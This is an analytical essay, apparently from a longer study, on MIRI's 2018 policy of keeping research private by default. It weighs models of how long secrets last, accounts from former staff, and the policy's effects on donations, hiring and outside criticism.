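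The assumption that *r* is constant is probably the least realistic. An idea may be nearly impossible to find until someone publishes a missing piece or builds a faster computer, and then many groups can find it at once. Suppose an idea is out of reach for everyone outside MIRI for six years, and then a new result puts it within reach of a hundred groups. The idea would stay private for about ten more weeks. MIRI could easily have mistaken those six years for evidence that outsiders were unlikely to find it.

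This pattern is more likely if deconfusion is serial, as Soares thinks. If outsiders need one insight before they can reach the next, keeping the first private also protects the second until somebody else supplies the first. MIRI's position would then also be more fragile than the averages suggest, because a single outside discovery could put a whole chain of its results within reach.

Ideas can also become public without anyone using them. Machine learning researchers, for instance, were not using logical induction two years after MIRI published it. If only one in ten leaks or rediscoveries attracts attention, the effective rates fall by a factor of ten, and the average lives in the example become 40 years, 14 years and just under two years.

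That makes secrecy look easier to maintain, but it also makes publishing look less dangerous, since most of what MIRI published would presumably go unnoticed too. Soares could reply that people pay more attention to a paper from MIRI than to the same idea from a stranger, and that MIRI would release only work it had made easy to understand.

The formula covers one idea, but MIRI had many. If it held ten independent secrets, each with an average life of four years, it would at first lose one about every five months. Some losses would be harmless, and a researcher who talked too freely might give away several secrets at once, so real losses would come in clusters.

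### Yudkowsky's standard for an AGI project

MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had thought about security in much more detail than the announcement suggests. *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022) lists the qualities an AGI project would need for him to call it good. He wrote the list in November 2017, a year before MIRI announced its policy, in answer to a question from an AI researcher.

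Four of the qualities are trustworthy leadership, a commitment to the common good, a deep understanding of how hard alignment is, and enough resources to stay ahead of less careful competitors. The other two are the ones that bear on secrecy. Research closure is the ability to keep ideas and code within a trustworthy group, so that they do not get out simply by default. Operational security is the ability to stop outsiders, including foreign intelligence agencies, from taking them. Yudkowsky described several levels of each:

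| Level | Research closure | Operational security |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Colleagues accept that some people want to keep things secret, but anyone who holds back an idea pays a moderate personal cost | Random people cannot wander through the building |
| Improving | A group inside the project works in secret with its leaders' approval, and colleagues accept caution about what might advance capabilities | A casual thief would fail; the project encrypts its files, and members of the secret group sign nondisclosure agreements |
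| Adequate | Everyone understands and agrees with closure, and people learn only what they need to know | A major government could not take the work unnoticed without unusual effort; the project screens its staff as a government would, and guards a server room with no outside connection |
| Excellent | None given | Military-grade security, which Yudkowsky thought would probably do more harm than good |

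MIRI's 2018 policy went well beyond the token level of closure on Yudkowsky's scale. MIRI withheld results by default, so researchers did not have to justify keeping one private, and it encouraged caution. But Soares wanted researchers to tell their colleagues about ideas immediately and worry about the danger later, whereas Yudkowsky's adequate level limits each person to what they need to know.

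MIRI could not fully achieve both secrecy and free discussion among its researchers. In the worked example, telling 5 people instead of 20 raises the average life of a secret from four years to ten. But it also restores some of the barriers that Soares wanted to remove, because researchers would again have to think before speaking to a colleague. Conjecture chose stricter secrecy. Each of its secret projects has a written list of the people who may know about it, and by default its staff are supposed to discuss these projects aloud and avoid writing about them.

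Soares did not describe any operational security, so it is unclear where the announced policy falls on that scale. This is weak evidence that MIRI had none, because organisations have good reasons not to publish their precautions. Conjecture, for example, left the details of its information security out of its published policy, which it said was meant to prevent accidental leaks and not to resist spies.

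It would also be unfair to hold MIRI to the adequate level. Yudkowsky meant that level for a project that already has a dangerous AGI and needs at least a year before it can use the system safely. In that year, anyone who got the code could remove the safety measures and cause a catastrophe. MIRI had no such system in 2018, its algorithms were far from practical use, and few outsiders would have seen any reason to steal them.

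Yudkowsky worried about leaks of ideas as well as code. He thought that if the key ideas leaked from a project on course to build an AGI it could align, someone else could build a dangerous AGI with a tenth of the labour. MIRI's problem was harder in one respect, because it wanted to protect ideas for far longer than a year. Conjecture found ideas the hardest things to track and keep secret, and preferred to keep whole projects or code repositories private where it could.

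Yudkowsky also wrote that, for any particular idea, somebody always objects that "someone else will probably publish a similar idea 6 months later" and treats anyone who disagrees as arrogant. He presented this as social pressure that a good project has to overcome, and did not say how often the objection is correct. At the 5% rate used above, 40 outside groups would have to be close to an idea for one of them to find it within six months on average. That is implausibly many for MIRI's theoretical work in 2018, but plausible for a way to train neural networks more cheaply.

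Even if the objection is correct, a short delay might still matter to an AGI project near completion. Yudkowsky thought such a project needed a lead of a year or two, and six months would be a large part of that. MIRI described its own work as early theory, so it could not defend short delays in the same way.

His list also raises a difficulty for MIRI's plan to choose whom to tell. He wrote that if a project with adequate closure joins one whose closure is only improving, the combined project's closure is only improving. Similarly, a secret that two groups share is only as safe as the less careful group keeps it. Soares was willing to share unfinished results with a suitably trustworthy project, but a year earlier Yudkowsky had written that no such AGI project existed or was close to existing. Unless that had changed, MIRI would have had to keep its insights among its own staff until such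 a project appeared.

### A security practitioner's objection

Yudkowsky thought a project could achieve adequate secrecy if it tried hard enough. In December 2019, a LessWrong commenter who had worked for much of their career in areas where people try to keep secrets argued that the whole AI-risk community had an unrealistic, even romantic, view of what secrecy could do for it.

The exchange began with Scott Garrabrant's *On the Chatham House Rule* (2018), a post about a common rule for meetings, under which people may repeat what they hear but may not reveal who said it. Garrabrant found the rule more demanding than people expect and suggested changes, such as a way for people to report their own mistakes. Ben Pace reviewed the post the following year and called it a useful example of a simple secrecy norm that breaks easily. The practitioner replied to the review with a much broader claim,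 that a group that adopts a lot of secrecy slows itself down badly, while organisations with more resources and more experience of penetrating secrecy learn nearly everything it knows.

Another participant answered that secrecy is extremely hard only for the few organisations that try to hide things from foreign governments, and not for friends who keep each other's confidences or companies such as Apple that hide what they are working on. The participant said MIRI's policy was not an attempt to keep secrets from the US government, so the practitioner would presumably have no objection to it. The participant added that withholding an idea can slow progress even if governments could obtain it, because many of the best researchers do not work for governments.

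The practitioner objected that Apple was a poor model because its secrets only have to last two or three years, and because a Google employee who stole one could not spread it around Google without risking dismissal. Somebody who stole an idea that could lead to a world-changing AI would have much less to fear from MIRI. The practitioner expected MIRI's secrets to get out eventually, but thought the main problem was that the policy would slow the people MIRI wanted to help more than the people it feared.

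In the practitioner's experience, secrecy among more than two or three people only slows information down, and information spreads in jumps when it reaches a new group. On this argument, MIRI's allies would learn of its ideas late, through rumour and after negotiating over what each person could say, because they were scattered across small organisations. A large AI company would take longer to hear of an idea, but once one employee had it, the company could tell everyone who needed it at once. MIRI could not fix this by telling only the people who needed to know, because it did not know who they were.

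The reply is right about MIRI's aims, and the practitioner's first objection, about governments and professional spies, mostly doesn't address them. The argument about allies is stronger because it does not depend on theft. Both sides accepted that secrecy causes delay, but disagreed about whom it would delay most. The practitioner's account fits ideas that only an organised effort could turn into more powerful AI. It fits less well if MIRI was right that hardly anyone outside was close, because an AI company would then have to recognise the value of an idea that most of the field considered odd before it could spread the idea.

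The practitioner also said that a new discovery may be a sign that conditions have made it easier for the next person to find. They had seen this with security flaws, which several people had sometimes found independently. They added that independent discovery often gets easier with time, as background knowledge improves. On that view, *r* tends to rise for as long as MIRI keeps an idea secret, so the formula makes long-lived secrets look safer than they are.

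The other point was that governments would probably leave MIRI alone until they thought it had something important, and then its secrets would be at much greater risk. But MIRI wanted influential people to take its ideas about AI seriously, and the more it succeeded, the less it could rely on being overlooked.

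## How did secrecy work inside MIRI?

In his announcement, Soares explained why MIRI wanted privacy but said little about the day-to-day rules for staff. Four people who worked there have described parts of them. Jessica Taylor, Garrabrant's colleague on logical induction, left in 2017, before the announcement. Buck Shlegeris took questions from outsiders in 2019, while on the staff. Thomas Kwa belonged to a small team that started in 2022, and Abram Demski left when MIRI closed his team in 2024. They worked in different years and on different projects, so one person's complaint is only weak evidence about the rest of MIRI's history.

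### The rule against asking, 2017

Taylor (2021), in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, traces the secrecy to 2017, when MIRI's leaders were coming to expect AGI sooner. (CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, is a training organisation with close ties to MIRI.) MIRI also dates the secrecy to 2017. Many researchers were working on secret projects, and Taylor learned almost nothing about them. MIRI told her and others not to ask colleagues what they were working on, because a colleague with a secret project might then have to reveal that they had one. Instead, researchers had to describe their projects to an executive, who could connect people doing similar work.

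Soares later wanted researchers to tell their colleagues about ideas straight away, but under the rule Taylor describes they would have struggled to know which colleague to tell. The executive would have had to notice every useful overlap among about 11 researchers, or about 55 possible pairs. Both accounts can be true if people talked freely within a project and the rule applied only between projects. MIRI may also have relaxed the rule by 2018.

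In the comments under Taylor's post, a reader who did not know how MIRI had applied the rule said that secrecy between colleagues is ordinary in military and intelligence work. People there need a security clearance and a valid need to know, even within a small group, and sometimes they cannot admit that a project exists. Taylor replied that she could accept some secrecy between colleagues, including about which projects exist. But she said the rule against asking hid only who was on a secret project, and nobody could get an AI insight from that. She thought that letting researchers admit to having a secret project without saying which one would plainly have served the stated purpose better, so she suspected another purpose, such as controlling people by isolating them from each other.

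Taylor's objection to the rule is strong, because MIRI had already disclosed in 2017 that it had exploratory projects it would not yet describe. Her inference about motive is much weaker, because people new to secrecy can write clumsy rules without any hidden purpose. Another commenter offered the innocent explanation that a group should set up a secrecy policy early and fix its faults while little is at stake, since it may be too late to do so safely once the group knows it has a dangerous secret. Someone else had the impression that many researchers liked the strictness because they found it easier to keep quiet in general than to track exactly what they could say. Taylor answered that the rule was compulsory.

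She had also wanted to write a blog post estimating when AI would arrive. People discouraged her, arguing that a real conversation about this among rationalists (the community around LessWrong) would make AI come sooner. She later published similar forecasts and invited readers to judge for themselves how dangerous they were.

This precaution went well beyond anything Soares defended in 2018. He worried about insights into how to build AI systems, which a forecast need not contain. A forecast could still do harm by drawing money and talent into the field, but Taylor doubted that AGI was close, and a forecast that it wasn't would give people little reason to hurry.

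Soares replied that he thought Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she recalled them, but that she had misunderstood him on some specific points. He also remembered that they regularly miscommunicated in the period before she left. His examples concerned plans for surviving advanced AI and some of Yudkowsky's tweets, not the secrecy. Taylor's post also connects her time at MIRI with a period of mental illness, and commenters dispute that connection.

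### Private work and public answers, 2019

In November 2019 Shlegeris, a MIRI researcher, invited questions from the public and said he spent about half his time on technical work, most of it on the nondisclosed-by-default research. He described this work as thinking about various kinds of mathematics and implementing things related to it. He warned that there were many questions he could not answer, but encouraged readers to ask anyway and let him decide whether to answer. He generally did not plan to show his answers to anyone else at MIRI first.

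Taylor thought MIRI should have had an arrangement like this in 2017. Shlegeris told everyone that he had secret work but did not say what it was. He could also decide for himself how much to say, which made sense because he spent the other half of his time on recruitment and outreach. He did most of MIRI's technical interviews for engineers and taught at its workshops for computer scientists, and no executive could have approved everything he said there.

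The rules between colleagues are harder to reconstruct. In *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023), Bird Concept compares a complaint from former employees with a scene in the film *Oppenheimer*. (Bird Concept and Raemon are the LessWrong user names of Kwa's two interviewers.) In the scene, the general in charge of the Manhattan Project wants each scientist to work on one piece of the bomb without learning enough to work out the rest. The scientists object that they cannot think clearly about a problem when they can see only part of it.

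Bird Concept imagined that MIRI's staff must have found it hard to build a component without knowing what it was for or which trade-offs mattered. Kwa had heard the same kind of complaint. Neither gave dates or said how many people had complained, so this is hearsay. It is plausible, though, because from 2017 MIRI was hiring engineers to write software that tested other people's ideas.

### One "info bubble", 2022–2023

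Kwa's team began in September 2022 with Kwa, Vivek Hebbar and Peter Barnett, and three more people joined over the following months. Soares mentored them for about four hours a day, one week in every six. They started with what Soares calls the "sharp left turn", the danger that an AI's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its alignment does. They gradually moved to more basic questions about how an idealised goal-directed mind would think.

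The project had one "info bubble." As Kwa understood it, members could share their own ideas outside the bubble at their discretion, but needed Soares's approval to share his. Soares withheld most of his detailed models even from the team because they were close to capabilities insights. According to Kwa, Soares reasoned that sharing them would have some benefits, but that the team could do good work without them if its members were good at research, and that its chance of success was too low to justify the risk.

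The argument is coherent, but when the project ended, Kwa still had not heard some of Soares's reasons for expecting a sharp left turn, the subject the team had set out to study. He thought full access to Soares's models would probably have made the project more successful, but he was not sure.

The rule about whose ideas were whose was also hard to apply. Bird Concept asked what happened if Soares mentioned an abstract way of looking at something and a team member used it to reach a new insight. Kwa said this had been a real problem, because the whole point of the project was to absorb Soares's way of thinking, so nearly everything the team came up with owed something to him. Before sharing an idea, they would have needed a long conversation about which insights it touched on and where those had come from. Kwa thought this discouraged them from sharing anything, and called it "pretty bad".

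Soares later corrected this account of the rule. He said he had made the agreement with Hebbar, and that the others' privacy obligations were to Hebbar and his best judgement, not to Soares. He had tried to tell the whole team this on various occasions, perhaps without success. Kwa had first written that keeping Soares's ideas private was a precondition of working with him. He then added that Soares had demanded this only in a couple of cases, and that in practice the team preferred to ask.

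If Soares is right, the team spent a year following a stricter rule than the one he thought he had set. Its members could have settled doubtful cases with a teammate instead of waiting for a mentor they saw one week in six. This happened with only one team and one mentor, and none of them acted in bad faith, so similar misunderstandings seem likely wherever people pass on secrecy rules by word of mouth.

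Jeremy Gillen, who joined in May 2023, found the security requirements "basically reasonable" and said he had learned more in six months than in any other part of his life. His view may differ from Kwa's partly because they were there at different times. Kwa cut his hours to a quarter in March 2023, and Barnett remembered things improving markedly around June, when the team finally understood what Soares wanted from them.

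Secrecy also doesn't explain everything that went wrong. Soares said that Hebbar had asked him to mentor the group, and that he was happy to offer money but reluctant to give much time. They settled for occasional attention and gave it what he called a "sad/grudging shot". The team was inexperienced, and Gillen estimated that communication problems with Soares made the project take about twice as long. Those problems would have existed under any publication policy, though Soares's decision to withhold his models probably made them worse.

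### The leak the team feared

The danger Soares described in 2018 came mostly from publication, but Kwa's team feared that ideas could leak through a conversation between friends. The theory was that Soares and Yudkowsky had a way of thinking that helped with both alignment and capabilities. If the team discussed its work with other alignment researchers, those researchers would pick up this way of thinking. It would then spread through the alignment community to OpenAI and speed up OpenAI's progress on capabilities.

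A way of thinking is harder to keep secret than a theorem. Lists like Conjecture's would not help, because nobody could track everyone who had picked it up. People also take their ways of thinking with them to the next job. Kwa planned to move to other kinds of alignment research, and said that after a year without impressive results he was less concerned about sharing most things.

A commenter called the theory an extraordinary thing to believe and asked what evidence the team had for it. Kwa answered that MIRI had invented unconventional things such as logical induction, and that many team members felt they had learned a lot over the year. Logical induction suggests that people at MIRI could think of things others had missed, but not that capabilities researchers would use them.

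Kwa then put rough numbers on the fear. He guessed that the way of thinking had a 15% chance of being useful. If it was, he gave it a 15% chance of spreading if the team was careful, and a 50% chance if the team talked to lots of people but did not publish. Multiplying the two gives the chance of a harmful leak. Kwa had previously been more confident in some of the team's methods and would have put the chance of usefulness at 45%, so there are two sets of results:

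| Chance that the way of thinking is useful | Chance of a harmful leak if the team is careful | Chance of a harmful leak if it talks to lots of people |
|---|---|---|
| 15% (his view in 2023) | 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% | 0.15 × 0.50 = 7.5% |
| 45% (his earlier view) | 0.45 × 0.15 = 6.75% | 0.45 × 0.50 = 22.5% |

Kwa rounded the first figure and gave the range as 2.5% to 7.5%. He concluded that the theory was unlikely but not extraordinary, and stressed that every number was very rough. The team had worried about a case in which it had little chance of a big success but a fixed 15% chance of greatly boosting capabilities research, whether it succeeded or not. In that case, the project could easily have done more harm than good on average.

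The team needed the difference between the two right-hand columns to decide how freely to talk. Talking to lots of people adds about 5 percentage points to the risk of a leak on Kwa's later view and about 16 on his earlier one. If a leak would do as much harm as the team's success would do good, then on the later view talking freely would have to raise the team's chance of success by more than about 5 points to be worthwhile. That is a lot for a project that Soares thought unlikely to succeed. If the harm were only a tenth as large, about half a point would be enough. So the answer depends mainly on how bad it would be to speed up capabilities research, which Kwa did not quantify.

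Kwa's estimate also includes only the harm, leaving out any benefit to alignment researchers. The way of thinking would have to pass through many of them to reach OpenAI in the way the team feared, and Soares presumably thought it was good for alignment as well.

Soares objected to how people described his belief. He thought he might have ideas that could speed up capabilities if he put his mind to it, but he was not confident that any of them would work. "Most ideas don't work!" he added. He also asked people not to attribute their misunderstandings of him to Yudkowsky. His correction fits a figure like 15% better than 45%. It also means that, in his view, the team was probably guarding something of no use to OpenAI, and did so because the consequences would be serious in the unlikely case that the ideas worked.

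### Kwa's verdict

Kwa concluded that the team had been "overly cautious" and should have shared more. He reasoned that because the team was stuck, its ideas were probably not very dangerous and it needed advice more. He also thought a sudden breakthrough was unlikely, so the team could have worked in public until its results became impressive and then gone private.

A commenter replied that this is not how information theory works, presumably because the early, unimpressive work may already contain what others need to reach the impressive result. Kwa agreed in theory, but said that machine learning does not advance by deducing everything that published information implies. He guessed that holding back the first paper with impressive results mattered most. In the meantime, he said, researchers could get feedback by talking to people or posting their less dangerous ideas. He accepted that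 a way of thinking was trickier than a specific result.

Kwa's proposal and Soares's policy depend on different beliefs about whether researchers can foresee danger. If Soares was right that they often cannot for years, a dull result published today might turn out to be dangerous. Kwa's proposal works if dangerous results usually look impressive from the start. Methods that make AI systems more powerful probably do, since people would notice the improvement. Soares has the better argument about foundational ideas of the kind MIRI mostly worked on, but he also has less reason to expect anyone to use them soon.

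The team's eventual conversation with Shlegeris is the clearest example of what it lost through secrecy. He pointed out so many problems with its research and its plan for having an effect that Kwa would have left earlier if he had heard them earlier. Shlegeris's main point was that the team's ideas were too similar to those of other computer scientists for much easy progress to remain. That point also undermines the case for secrecy, as does Kwa's discovery that another alignment group was already thinking about some of the same problems.

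The rules did not forbid this conversation, at least about the team's own ideas. Kwa complained that sorting out which ideas those were took so much effort that people stayed quiet. The same thing seems to have happened under the 2017 rule, if the commenter was right that some researchers preferred silence to keeping track of what they could say. An estimate of a secrecy rule's drawbacks therefore has to include the conversations that the rule allows but people avoid.

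### Demski's view in 2024

Demski co-wrote *Embedded Agency* and also worked in secret at MIRI, so he could compare public and secret research. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) still thought that some worthwhile work should be private or even highly secretive. He roughly meant dangerous work on AI capabilities, a much smaller category than MIRI's default covered.

Demski, one of MIRI's best-known researchers, wrote that MIRI had left him with a "somewhat burned-out feeling" about highly secretive work, partly because he found it hard to see how such work could do any good. The idea at MIRI was always that something would happen if the researchers came up with something good enough, but it was unclear, at least to him, what that would be. Soares had left this open in 2018, and Demski still could not tell almost six years later. Demski added that it was not easy to say how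 public work would help either.

Demski also thought that the lack of public feedback slows secretive research down significantly, "contrary to some views at MIRI". Some of his colleagues evidently still believed, as Soares had in 2018, that privacy made research faster. Demski planned to write more in public and to open more of his research video calls to anyone who wanted to listen. He had tried this a little and felt it was going well.

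Demski was asking the public for money in the same post, which gave him some reason to praise openness. But he also wrote that some research should stay secret and that the case for public work had its own problems, which people trying to please donors don't usually say.

### Did closed rooms let people think more freely?

In his "walls" argument, Soares claims that people avoid possibly dangerous thoughts when they might publish, and that a closed room frees them to think those thoughts.

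Kwa's public behaviour offers some support for the claim about avoidance. While explaining Soares's research method, he said he was being vague because he was unsure how much Soares would want him to share. When a reader asked how an AI's ability to reason about its own reasoning might relate to its ability to do science, he first said that he did not like to speculate on capabilities. He had just spent a year at MIRI and may have learned the habit there. Taylor recalls people at MIRI telling her that she was endangering the world by talking openly about AI in the abstract. A person who hears this often will probably see more thoughts as dangerous and avoid them, whether or not the conversation is private.

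The claim about closed rooms holds up less well. It requires the people inside to talk freely to one another, and they did not in the two periods with detailed accounts. In 2017 researchers could not ask about each other's projects. In 2022 and 2023 the person with the most to say kept most of it from his own team, even though the team was already inside the bubble. Both restrictions followed from the worry that justified the closed room, that anyone who hears an idea might pass it on. A person who takes that danger seriously will hesitate to tell a new colleague for the same reason he hesitates to publish.

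The argument may still hold for a few people who have trusted each other for years, as may have been the case at the retreats Soares described in 2018. A group of novices whom he mentored reluctantly was a much harder test. The accounts of the policy also come largely from people who had left or whose projects had ended. People who were happy with it had less reason, and perhaps less freedom, to write about it.

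Even where privacy helped people think freely, it may not have improved their thinking. Demski's complaint was about feedback, and a researcher can feel uninhibited while working for months on an idea that a knowledgeable outsider would have quickly talked them out of. The researchers whose impressions Soares reported in 2018 would have felt freer whether or not their thinking had improved.

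## What did the policy cost in funding, recruits and outside criticism?

Soares had warned that the policy would make it harder for MIRI to raise money, find recruits and get useful feedback, and that it would slow researchers elsewhere. He also expected social difficulties and extra administration, which are described mostly in staff members' accounts. The effect on fundraising is the easiest to check.

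### Donations and grants

MIRI opened its yearly fundraiser on 26 November 2018, four days after announcing the policy. The fundraiser raised $946,981 from 345 donors (MIRI, 2018). It passed its first target of $500,000 but fell about $250,000 short of its second target of $1.2 million.

The shortfall is weak evidence that secrecy put donors off. MIRI had missed a fundraising target before, when it was still publishing most of its results. Some of the large donors of 2017 had made their money on Ethereum and probably had less to give after its price collapsed in 2018.

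A year later MIRI (2019) set a December fundraising goal of $1 million. It expected to spend about $6.8 million in 2020, so meeting the goal would have covered only about 15% of that year's budget. MIRI wanted the money mainly to keep its reserves between 1.25 and 1.5 years of spending while it continued hiring.

In December 2020 MIRI held no formal fundraiser. MIRI (2020) explained that its research was in transition, that it would make its case to donors once its plans were firmer, and that it had already received strong support that year:

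| Source | Amount | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $4.38 million | 69% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, including a new award of $563,000 | $903,000 | 14% |
| Other contributors | about $1.1 million | 17% |

Open Philanthropy advises Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, on their giving. The Survival and Flourishing Fund began in 2019 with money originally from Jaan Tallinn, a philanthropist who has long funded work on existential risk. The total of about $6.4 million covered most of MIRI's spending for the year, which was slightly above $7.4 million and included unplanned pandemic costs.

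MIRI did not run short of money in the first two years of the policy. Its reserves covered about 1.5 years of spending in late 2018 and about 1.4 years in late 2019, although its budget for the coming year had grown by roughly 40% in between. It depended heavily on one funder, Open Philanthropy, which planned to pay for about half the budget when it began making large grants to MIRI in 2017 and supplied more than two-thirds of MIRI's support in 2020.

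### Paying for research that donors cannot read

Donors outside those two institutions had a harder decision. Many relied on a yearly review of AI-safety charities by a LessWrong user called Larks, who compared what each organisation had published with what it had spent. *A Maximally Lazy Guide To Giving To Charity In 2019* (2019), a post on the popular blog Slate Star Codex, sent readers to the review and told those who only wanted the verdicts to search for the conclusions. Larks had written these in a simple cipher so that people would think for themselves first.

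The reviewer had been a summer fellow at MIRI under its earlier name, had friends there and had donated to it for many years. In December 2018 the reviewer stopped donating, citing the lack of disclosure as the main reason and MIRI's large budget and reserves as a second, and gave some of the money instead to the alignment group at UC Berkeley. The reviewer made the same decision in 2019, when MIRI spent about $6 million.

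The review accepted that donors should not push researchers to reveal dangerous ideas in exchange for funding, and that if someone had to do secret research, it was unclear who would do it much better than MIRI. But a group might also publish nothing because it had found nothing, enjoyed believing it had exciting secrets, or was doing something wrong. Donors who fund secret work on trust will sometimes fund such a group.

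The reviewer considered several ways around the problem and thought none of them solved it:

- Donors could trust researchers of exceptional moral character whose principles they understood. The reviewer did not think MIRI met that standard, and did not think many other organisations did either.
- Large donors could read the secret work and vouch for it to small ones. If MIRI had such an arrangement, it had kept it secret from the reviewer.
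- Employees might expose wrongdoing without exposing dangerous ideas.

The last of these would have worked badly under the rule Taylor described, since staff who may not ask what their colleagues are doing would struggle to notice problems. The second is the most practical. A foundation could send one trusted mathematician to spend a week with the researchers, though one more person would then know the secrets. In the worked example with one outside group, that extra person would shorten a secret's average life from four years to about three years and ten months, which seems a small loss for an independent opinion on millions of dollars of research.

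Vanessa Kosoy, whose research MIRI funded, replied to the 2019 review that the policy had no direct effect on her. She published the vast majority of her work, before and after 2018, and held back mostly early, undeveloped ideas. She thought it fair to judge an organisation only by its public output, but saw no reason to rule one out for also having private output. She compared doing so to judging a charity by its overheads instead of by what it achieves with its whole budget.

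That is a sensible rule, but it doesn't help MIRI. If a donor counts only public work and MIRI spends most of its money on private work, its public work has to be several times as good as other groups' to compete. Kosoy's own practice is also in some tension with Soares's argument for closed research. She said she doesn't pursue a line of inquiry when she thinks it would increase risk, while Soares wanted privacy so that researchers would stop avoiding such lines. However, he was worried about researchers who avoided them without thinking, and Kosoy did so deliberately, after considering the danger.

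Another reader defended MIRI from its record. They had supported MIRI because its general outlook seemed coherent and had led it to take the danger from AI seriously early on, not because experts were checking its papers. They found most of the papers confusing and first felt they understood the research when they read *Embedded Agency*. They also pointed out that MIRI had hesitated for months over logical induction, a real result, so its reluctance to publish in 2018 did not imply that it had no results. They added that MIRI had solved the original tiling-agents problem under the new policy, and that a leading philosophy journal had recently accepted one of its papers on decision theory.

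This record is good evidence that MIRI was honest about its reasons, but weaker evidence that the private work was good. The journal paper came from the public programme, and outsiders could not check the tiling-agents result because MIRI had not released it. The reader wanted MIRI to write up at least a few clear results over the following years, and admitted to depending on its annual reports. The reader feared that without them, supporters might learn only after several years that MIRI had long thought the research was doomed.

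The reader also teased the reviewer for worrying in consecutive paragraphs that MIRI had no good research and that it was hiding its best research. The two worries are compatible, because a donor who cannot see the work doesn't know whether it is poor and the money was wasted, or good and the rest of the field has gone without it.

### Why the large funders stayed

Open Philanthropy had a particular reason to value published results. Before the logical induction paper, it compared the MIRI work it had examined to what a bright graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. In 2017 it awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, largely because the paper had impressed one reviewer.

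MIRI had spent months unsure whether to make its logical induction result public. Under the rule it adopted in 2018, it would have needed a specific reason to release the result, which had no obvious use in making AI safer. If MIRI had adopted the policy two years earlier, it might never have received the grant. The grant ran for three years, so when the policy began, some of MIRI's income was already promised because of its open work.

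That doesn't explain 2020, when Open Philanthropy gave more in one year than it had promised for three, after MIRI had shown the public little for two years. The foundation published only short explanations of its grants, and in 2019 it set up a special committee to decide on grants to organisations in the effective altruism movement, to which MIRI has close ties. Open Philanthropy may have received private briefings. It may also have decided that MIRI's approach was different enough from everyone else's to be worth funding anyway, a common argument for giving to MIRI even among people who doubted its agenda.

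Personal trust mattered as well. One donor, who first gave to MIRI before the policy, had talked with its researchers over about three years and still didn't follow some of their reasoning. He gave partly because several times they had failed to explain an idea to him and then succeeded more than a year later. For example, he had once thought decision theory more or less irrelevant to AI safety, but had come to see how it could matter. A donor like him could tolerate a few years of silence, but under the policy new donors had much less opportunity to build trust as he had, by watching unclear ideas become clear.

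### Recruits

MIRI came closer to its hiring goal than to its fundraising targets. It had wanted around ten new research staff in two years and would have nine by February 2020. Its recent hires included a software engineer who had worked at Google and OpenAI, an independent researcher with a degree in physics and philosophy, and a graduating mathematics student. MIRI planned to add around ten more by the end of 2021.

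MIRI recruited these people largely through personal contact instead of papers. It ran eight workshops for computer scientists in 2019, planned ten for 2020, and called them the best way it knew to find and develop promising people. It reported that its programmes had led to a good number of hires at MIRI and at other AI-safety organisations. Edward Kmett, who had joined in 2018, also helped it recruit through his contacts among Haskell programmers. New staff could also keep publishing. Evan Hubinger, for example, joined in 2019 with a research agenda he had already posted in public, and continued to publish.

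Soares therefore seems to have been right that workshops could offset much of the damage to recruitment. But the number of hires doesn't show how many good people never considered MIRI, or how good the nine were compared with those a more visible programme would have attracted. Running ten workshops a year also takes up researchers' time, which the policy was partly meant to save.

Donald Hobson worried about trainees who might join in five years, a longer period than these figures cover. The closest test is Kwa's team, which started almost four years after the announcement. Its members were mostly inexperienced and spent much of their time learning how Soares thought. If he had written more of this down in 2018, they might have arrived knowing it. Soares would have expected this to help less, since he believed people misread even the papers MIRI did publish. The case fits Hobson's prediction,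 but one small team with a reluctant mentor isn't enough to confirm it.

### Researchers elsewhere

Alex Turner, the doctoral student who commented as TurnTrout, had feared duplicating MIRI's work. His fear was reasonable because he planned to study how to build agents that have little impact on the world or optimize only mildly, and the one concrete question in Soares's announcement was whether a loophole-free limit on optimization exists.

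Turner went ahead, and in 2019 he and two co-authors published a method for discouraging agents from doing irreversible damage. The agent avoids actions that would greatly change its ability to achieve a range of other, randomly chosen goals. The paper impressed the charity reviewer. One drawback of MIRI's policy is that outsiders can't tell whether MIRI already had a similar result that this work duplicated.

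MIRI kept collaborating in areas where it published. In 2019 Hubinger and Garrabrant wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* with others, including people connected with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and OpenAI. The paper examines how a trained system might come to pursue goals of its own. In 2020 Stuart Armstrong, a MIRI research associate, worked with three DeepMind researchers on how agents can manipulate the process by which they learn their goals, and MIRI listed that work among its highlights of the year. The policy left most of these relationships intact, though it cut other groups off from the 2017 directions and whatever else stayed private.

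The loss may also have been small because few outsiders had used MIRI's research when it was public. The reader who defended MIRI recalled that academia and industry mostly ignored it. A handful of people, including Paul Christiano, engaged seriously, and at least two of them said they didn't see why the approach would work. The reader concluded that openness had brought MIRI little scrutiny. This supports Soares's decision not to worry much about slowing other people down. But MIRI may still have lost useful feedback, because the policy shut out those few informed sceptics, who can be more helpful than a large audience.

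### Outside criticism

The comments under Bensinger's post show how much outsiders could criticise when they knew only the themes of the research. Charlie Steiner wondered what an alternative to neural networks and gradient descent would look like. He reasoned that any model able to recognise cats in pictures will be very complicated, and doubted that choosing a different kind of model would prevent that. He suggested that researchers could perhaps hide the complexity by building the model from reusable parts, each small enough for a person to understand, with few connections between them.

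This is a serious objection to the hope of making a system's thinking transparent from the start. MIRI may have had an answer, or may have been trying something like Steiner's suggestion, but the policy kept him from finding out. It also made it harder for MIRI to learn from him about any weaknesses in its answer.

John Maxwell made a more basic criticism, arguing that MIRI was confusing itself by using the word "optimization" for two different things. In machine learning, it usually means finding the highest or lowest value of a mathematical function. MIRI used it for that and also for an agent's efforts to make the world match its preferences. Maxwell thought the two had little in common, since researchers often solve them with quite different algorithms. Such criticism was especially useful to MIRI because its main aim was to clear up confusion, and people who share an office and a vocabulary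 are less likely to offer it.

The charity reviewer saw a similar problem in MIRI's public work. In 2019 the reviewer looked at two academic philosophers' critiques of functional decision theory, MIRI's account of rational choice. The reviewer thought the critiques were mostly wrong, but that they showed MIRI's researchers had misunderstood some of the academic work they were attacking. The reviewer suspected that secrecy had since made MIRI's isolation worse. That is only a guess, and the misunderstanding arose in research that MIRI published. But outsiders found this mistake because they could read the papers. Only colleagues could catch similar mistakes in the private research, and Kwa's regret that his team heard outside criticism so late suggests that they did not always do so.

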